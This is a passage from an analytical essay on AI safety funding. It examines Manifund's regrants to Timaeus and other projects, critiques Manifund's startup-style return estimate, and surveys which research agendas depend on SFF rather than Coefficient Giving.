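It is less clear that Timaeus needed the regrants. Richardson thought the group would probably have got its later money anyway, and valued the regrants mainly for starting the work several months sooner. But Hoogland told him that other funders could see who was backing the work and why, and that he was "pretty sure" this had helped with SFF. Both accounts can be partly true, because Timaeus applied to SFF before it got the regrants but SFF decided afterwards.

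Both of Timaeus's other applications may have been requests for Tallinn's money, so Lightspeed may not have been a separate fallback. The Survival and Flourishing Fund reported that Tallinn asked it to include $9.62 million of Lightspeed's grants in its total for the second half of 2023.

Coefficient later funded the agenda too. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of the funder's grants from before it changed its name, includes $1,557,000 for Timaeus's operating expenses. Longterm Wiki's *Timaeus — Operating Expenses*, a copy of the grant record, dates the grant to January 2025, about 17 months after the first regrants. According to the record, the funder thought the research could lead to valuable applications in alignment. Manifund says Coefficient gave another $2 million that year. These grants are better evidence of Coefficient's opinion of Timaeus than the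 later grant to Resolution, because they went to Timaeus alone.

The agenda also seems to have established itself. The group found sharp transitions in small models and, in larger ones, smoother stages that the same mathematics could describe. It developed ways to estimate the local learning coefficient, which measures how much a network's internal numbers can change before its behaviour does. Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, part of an online survey of the field, estimates that 10–50 people work full-time on this kind of research.

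By 2024 Timaeus no longer relied on regrantors. In *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, Timaeus asked Manifund's donors for $670,000 for four further projects and received $80,680, or 12%. Adam Gleave, a regrantor who runs FAR.AI and informally advises Timaeus, praised the team but warned others not to defer to him on the research. He didn't know the theory well enough to judge it, and he had seen other elegant theories of neural networks explain little.

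According to Hoogland's final report (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Coefficient and SFF covered the rest of the group's costs. The team dropped or reshaped all four projects. It never built its planned detector for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave), but someone else independently proposed and completed a similar project, with good results. Some of this research might therefore have happened without Timaeus.

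### The claim that one grant repaid the program

Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) values the regrants to Timaeus as if they had been investments in a startup. Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023. In 2026 it merged into Resolution, which got $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that, or $32 million, about 53 times what it raised in 2023. At that rate, the regrantors' $143,000 would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the $5.2 million Manifund reports as its total regranting budget to date.

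Manifund says the figure treats all the donations in one year as a single funding round and assumes that Timaeus "sold" the same amount of imaginary equity each year. Changing one input at a time gives the following results.

| What changes | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (Manifund's figure) | $7.6M |
| Timaeus gets credit for half of Resolution | $19.1M |
| Timaeus gets credit for a tenth of Resolution | $3.8M |
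| Only the unconditional part of the grant counts | $5.2M |
| Later donors dilute earlier ones by a fifth each year | $3.9M |
| Timaeus had a 75% chance of succeeding without the regrants | $1.9M |

Manifund thinks about half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus, so it intends the 20% of the credit it gives Timaeus to be a cautious estimate. The claim that the grant to Timaeus repaid the program holds if Timaeus deserves at least 14%. However, Coefficient named only Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's leader, when it described its grant to Resolution. According to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026), Resolution was about a month old when it announced the money, so Coefficient must have relied on the founders' earlier work, including whatever it thought of Timaeus.

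The unconditional part of the grant is $108 million. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the other $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs. Without the $52 million, the $143,000 is worth about $5.16 million, just short of Manifund's budget.

Investors in a startup usually buy newly created shares, which dilutes everyone else's stake. If donors had bought a fifth of Timaeus this way in each of the next three years, the regrantors' stake would have shrunk to about half its original size.

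The last row of the table affects the result most. An early investor in a successful company earns the same return even if someone else would have invested instead, but a donor who wants to do good should count only the good that would not have happened without the donation. On Manifund's figures, the regrants to Timaeus covered the program's cost only if there was at least a 68% chance that Timaeus would have failed without them. Richardson, writing for Manifund a year earlier, thought it would probably have found the money elsewhere. If he was right, the $143,000 was worth less than $3.8 million on this measure, plus something for letting Timaeus start sooner, which could still make it an excellent grant.

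Treating all of 2023 as one round also gives regranting and the S-process the same 53-fold return, so the calculation can't favour regranting. SFF's $455,000 would now be worth about $24 million, three times as much as the regrants. Manifund could have made a less modest estimate, because the regrants would have returned more than 200-fold if they had been a separate round for the same amount of equity.

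### What a return like this rewards

A company's share price reflects the profits investors expect, but the size of a grant reflects how much the work costs and how much the funder is willing to spend on it. Resolution plans to buy a lot of computing and pay well above the usual nonprofit salaries, so it needs a large grant. A mathematician who made an equally important discovery might never need more than $300,000 a year, and their first funder would seem to have made a poor investment if judged by the size of later grants.

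Manifund's measure also depends heavily on Coefficient's opinion, because Coefficient gives most of the field's money. If a regrantor backs an agenda that Coefficient never likes, the agenda will probably stay small and the measured return will be close to nothing, even if the agenda is sound. The surest way for a regrantor to score well is to predict what Coefficient will want to fund in two years and fund it now.

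Finding promising work early is a valuable skill because the work can start sooner. But regrantors who have it will mostly bring forward grants that the central funder would have made later. The Future Fund's staff thought they would have been happy to make about 80% of the fund's regrants by value themselves, so regranting may mostly be a way to find work earlier.

Manifund would like successful early donors to gain more influence over later grants, just as successful investors have more money to invest. If it gave larger budgets to the regrantors whose grantees later raised the most money relative to their grants, it would gradually fill the program with people who agree with Coefficient. It could avoid this by judging grants on what the grantees achieved, but that takes far more work.

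### The other successes on Manifund's list

Manifund chose six success stories from the 201 projects its regrantors have funded. A staff member asked Claude Cowork, an AI tool made by Anthropic, to rank the best regrants in retrospect, and used its top five and its eighth. The six cases account for about $740,000 of the $5.1 million regranted.

Besides Timaeus and the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge, Manifund's list includes the projects below. Most of the details come from Manifund, which uses these cases to raise money.

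| Project | Regrants | Was this its first outside money? | Who paid later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rob Long, AI consciousness | $7,200 | Not stated | Macroscopic and Longview, among others |
| Neuronpedia, interpretability tools | $2,500 | Yes | The Long-Term Future Fund, SFF and others |
| Joseph Bloom, interpretability tools | $25,000 | Not stated | He now works at UK AISI |
| ChinaTalk, journalism | $38,000 | Yes | Emergent Ventures, Macroscopic and Coefficient |
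| Apollo Research, tests for scheming | $335,000 | No, it already had $2M | Investors, about $20M by Manifund's estimate |

Hindsight makes these cases hard to interpret. If 3% of all small AI safety projects did very well whoever funded them, 201 projects would produce about six successes without any skill in choosing them. To show that its regrantors choose unusually well, Manifund would have to compare their record with that of similar projects they turned down. It can fairly reply that the purpose of funding risky projects is to get a few big successes. But those successes show what early money can do only if the projects needed it.

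Long studies whether AI systems might be conscious and deserve moral consideration. In October 2023 Joel Becker paid for five weeks of Long's time so he could work on this instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4. Long called the grant "absolutely clutch". But it covered only five weeks, and Becker described Long as a leading expert with good connections at AI companies, so Long might well have found another way to continue.

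This case is better evidence than Timaeus on whether regranting widened the range of agendas funded, because Eleos seems to have grown without relying on Coefficient. Longview has had a fund for digital minds, and Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, lists AI welfare among its priorities. Both are central funders with their own staff, so the agenda needed a regrantor for a few weeks and has since depended on central funders whose interests differ from Coefficient's.

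The grants to Neuronpedia and Bloom supported interpretability, which the large AI companies were already pursuing. Neuronpedia started as a game and became a set of tools used by researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Bloom had been working independently for six months when he got his grant, which paid for six more. He used it to release SAELens, a software library that helps researchers break a network's activity into parts they can interpret. The grants may have given an established agenda better tools, but they did not fund a new one. SAELens still receives small grants, including $7,000 from Neel Nanda in August 2025.

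ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, had been running on $35,000 a year. Becker thought that philanthropists avoided work on China because they lacked expertise and feared the politics, and that advertisers could be nervous for the same reasons. If so, there was good reason to expect that nobody else would fund ChinaTalk. Coefficient later overcame its reluctance and did fund it.

Apollo received nearly half the money that went to the six, but it is the weakest case because Open Philanthropy and SFF had already given it $2 million. The regrants added about 17% to that. Manifund called the grant less exciting than the others for this reason. By 2025 Manifund was telling regrantors that an organisation that had raised $1 million was probably already known to Open Philanthropy and others.

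A regrantor is also much less likely than in 2023 to be the only person willing to make a small grant, such as $5,000 to a student. By November 2026 BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation, had made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200, nearly all of them that year, according to Manifund. It decides on its smallest grants in five days on average. In September Coefficient, one of BlueDot's main funders, handed BlueDot its program for people changing careers.

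### Which agendas rely on SFF?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is a better place to look for agendas that the centre doesn't support, because its grants are larger and many go to the same people year after year. The table below groups the technical research on SFF's 2025 list. It leaves out policy groups, most training programs and organisations with very mixed work, such as the Center for AI Safety. The groups shown received $6.7 million, about a fifth of the round.

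| Type of research | Recipients | Amount | Share offered as matching pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | AFFINE (two grants), CORAL, Eisenstat, Wentworth, Lorell, Payor | $1.67M | 0% |
| Related mathematics | Topos Institute, Live Theory | $0.35M | 26% |
| Ideas from other sciences | PIBBSS, ACS Research | $1.72M | 76% |
| Evaluations and demonstrations of dangerous behaviour | METR, Palisade Research | $1.68M | 81% |
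| Broad alignment research | FAR.AI, University of Toronto | $1.02M | 75% |
| Developmental interpretability | Timaeus | $0.28M | 75% |

The last column is a rough sign of how much each group depended on SFF, because a matching pledge pays out only if other donors also give. None of the agent foundations grants included one. Their applicants may have doubted that anyone else would give, or they may have wanted to avoid the trouble of raising matching funds, since independent researchers tend to have no fundraising staff. Two thirds of all recipients in the round had no pledge either, so the lack of one doesn't prove that a group depended on SFF.

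FAR.AI, by contrast, would probably have done nearly the same work without SFF's money. It accepted a pledge that required it to raise four dollars elsewhere for every dollar from SFF. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient and Schmidt Sciences, as well as SFF, among FAR.AI's main supporters in 2025. SFF's $919,000 was at most about 3% of the more than $30 million total.

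The agent foundations researchers also got a larger share of their money early. Speculators had given them about $630,000 before the round ended, well over a third of what the S-process recommended for them, compared with about a fifth across the whole round. James Payor had already received slightly more than his final recommendation, and John Wentworth more than three quarters of his, so the S-process added little for either of them.

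At least two of the technical groups in the table, FAR.AI and Timaeus, also had money from Coefficient. They account for about 18% of the $6.7 million. The overlap could be much larger, because a search by name can miss recipients whose grants go through another charity. In 2025, for example, SFF paid Wentworth and David Lorell through Lightcone, and CORAL through a charity called Ashgro.

Most SFF grants are also for "general support", so the amounts show which groups SFF trusted, but only roughly what research it funded. Counting the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's $1.6 million would nearly double the total for agent foundations, but SFF doesn't say how much of that money went to research.

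### What the centre pays for in alignment theory

Agent foundations is the best candidate for an agenda that relies on delegated money, but Coefficient does fund mathematical work on alignment. Longterm Wiki's *The University of Texas at Austin — Research on AI Safety* lists a May 2025 grant of $1,650,000 over three years for Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who studies the limits of efficient computation. That is almost exactly the total of SFF's seven agent foundations grants.

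Coefficient has since gone much further, supporting Resolution, which wants to use AI systems to help prove results about alignment, and Jacob Tsimerman's new institute, which will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The claim that Coefficient neglects alignment theory is therefore out of date. It may still favour theory with links to established mathematics and computer science, and leave out researchers who start from the question of what an agent is.

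Coefficient's stated interests also support this. In its 2025 call for technical proposals, Open Philanthropy asked for work on inputs that make language models break their developers' rules, especially when the models do so competently and in pursuit of a goal. Several groups in the SFF table, including FAR.AI and Palisade, could apply for this funding. Agent foundations researchers would struggle to fit their work into this research area, though it was only one of the areas in the call.

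None of this proves that Coefficient rejected agent foundations. Its public list shows only what it funded, and Manifund found that the list omits some very large grants. Coefficient could match SFF's spending on agent foundations with about 0.5% of its 2025 total, which would be easy to overlook. Grant size is another possible explanation. Four of the seven SFF grants went to research led by one person, and a busy grantmaker could reasonably prefer to deal with one large organisation. But Coefficient does sometimes make small grants, including $59,400 to a laboratory at Berkeley, and Manifund puts its smallest at $12,000.

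Manifund's latest cycle also included some unusual agendas. Three regrantors gave $80,000 for the work on agents that AI systems can't communicate with. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project gave half of it, after checking the team's reputation with people he trusted. He also gave $40,000 to the project *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models*. Two regrantors gave $30,000 to Compassion in Machine Learning, which works on getting AI systems to care about animals, and SFF recommenders proposed $83,000 for it the same year.

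Together these three projects received about 7% of the cycle's money. Their grants are more likely than most to have funded an agenda that would otherwise have gone without, because few other funders have shown interest in these projects. Macroscopic may be an exception because it supports work on cooperation between advanced AI systems. The sums would pay for a researcher or two for part of a year, which is enough to continue work on an idea but not to test it properly.

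### Organisations that Coefficient can't or won't fund

The clearest cases of reliance on delegated money are particular organisations rather than research agendas. Manifund's regrantors gave Lightcone $135,000 in the latest cycle, arguing that it was hard to fund elsewhere. SFF recommended nearly ten times as much in 2025, $1.3 million, so Manifund's regrantors couldn't make up the difference if Tallinn's recommenders lost interest.

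Gleave gave $100,000 to SaferAI, a French group that rates how well AI companies manage risk, partly because the group couldn't take money from Open Philanthropy. He also thought it was one of very few policy groups in the European Union to have had any influence. SFF recommended another $311,000 for SaferAI in 2025. Richardson worried that the group was growing too fast for its fairly inexperienced leaders.

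Gleave didn't explain why SaferAI couldn't accept the money. Manifund has said that Open Philanthropy sometimes sees a good opportunity but can't fund it, for example because of the risk to its reputation. In those cases regrantors help because they are a separate source of money, and they don't need special knowledge or unusual opinions about research.

Apart Research, which trains newcomers through short research competitions, is a more ambiguous case. In its 2025 appeal on Manifund, Apart said that its funding would end in June, and four regrantors gave it $115,000, of which $100,000 came from Richard Ngo. But Open Philanthropy, the central funder, already knew Apart well. According to Longterm Wiki's *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)*, it had given Apart $161,280 that January for monthly competitions, following a grant in 2022. It was apparently willing to pay for the events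 but not for all of Apart's other costs. The regrantors probably kept more of the organisation going than Open Philanthropy would have, so their money probably made a difference, but it didn't add a new agenda.

Delegated schemes have their own limits on whom they can fund. Manifund reports that in September 2026 the head of Survival and Flourishing Corp, which administers SFF's grants, said the company had not gone ahead with some grants that the recommenders wanted. The company doesn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to support work likely to inflame public debate about AI.

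It also asked nine outside organisations for opinions on 30–35 proposed grants whose benefits and harms were in dispute. Four are named, and three of those (the Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI and the Foundation for American Innovation) were SFF grantees in 2025. The company says the panel has no formal role in the S-process and its opinions are not binding. Even so, established organisations now have a say on the sort of contested projects for which one keen recommender matters most.

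Relying on a single scheme can also leave an agenda vulnerable to that scheme's decisions about individual researchers. In October 2026 SFF withdrew its latest recommendation for Wentworth, one of the best-known agent foundations researchers, because of public statements he had made. He kept an early Speculation Grant that SFF had already paid. In 2025 he had received about 15% of the money in the agent foundations row of the table, so a decision about one person's public conduct could noticeably reduce the agenda's funding.

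Agent foundations researchers now have a few more places to apply. ILIAD, which supports foundational alignment research, takes proposals from people outside universities, though it doesn't publish the size of its grants. Lightcone runs a fund for work on corrigibility, which means making AI systems that people can correct or switch off. In its first round, the fund gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. Resolution plans to regrant a small part of its $160 million to alignment researchers elsewhere. If some of that reaches agent foundations, Coefficient's money will support the agenda after all, through people it didn't choose for that purpose.
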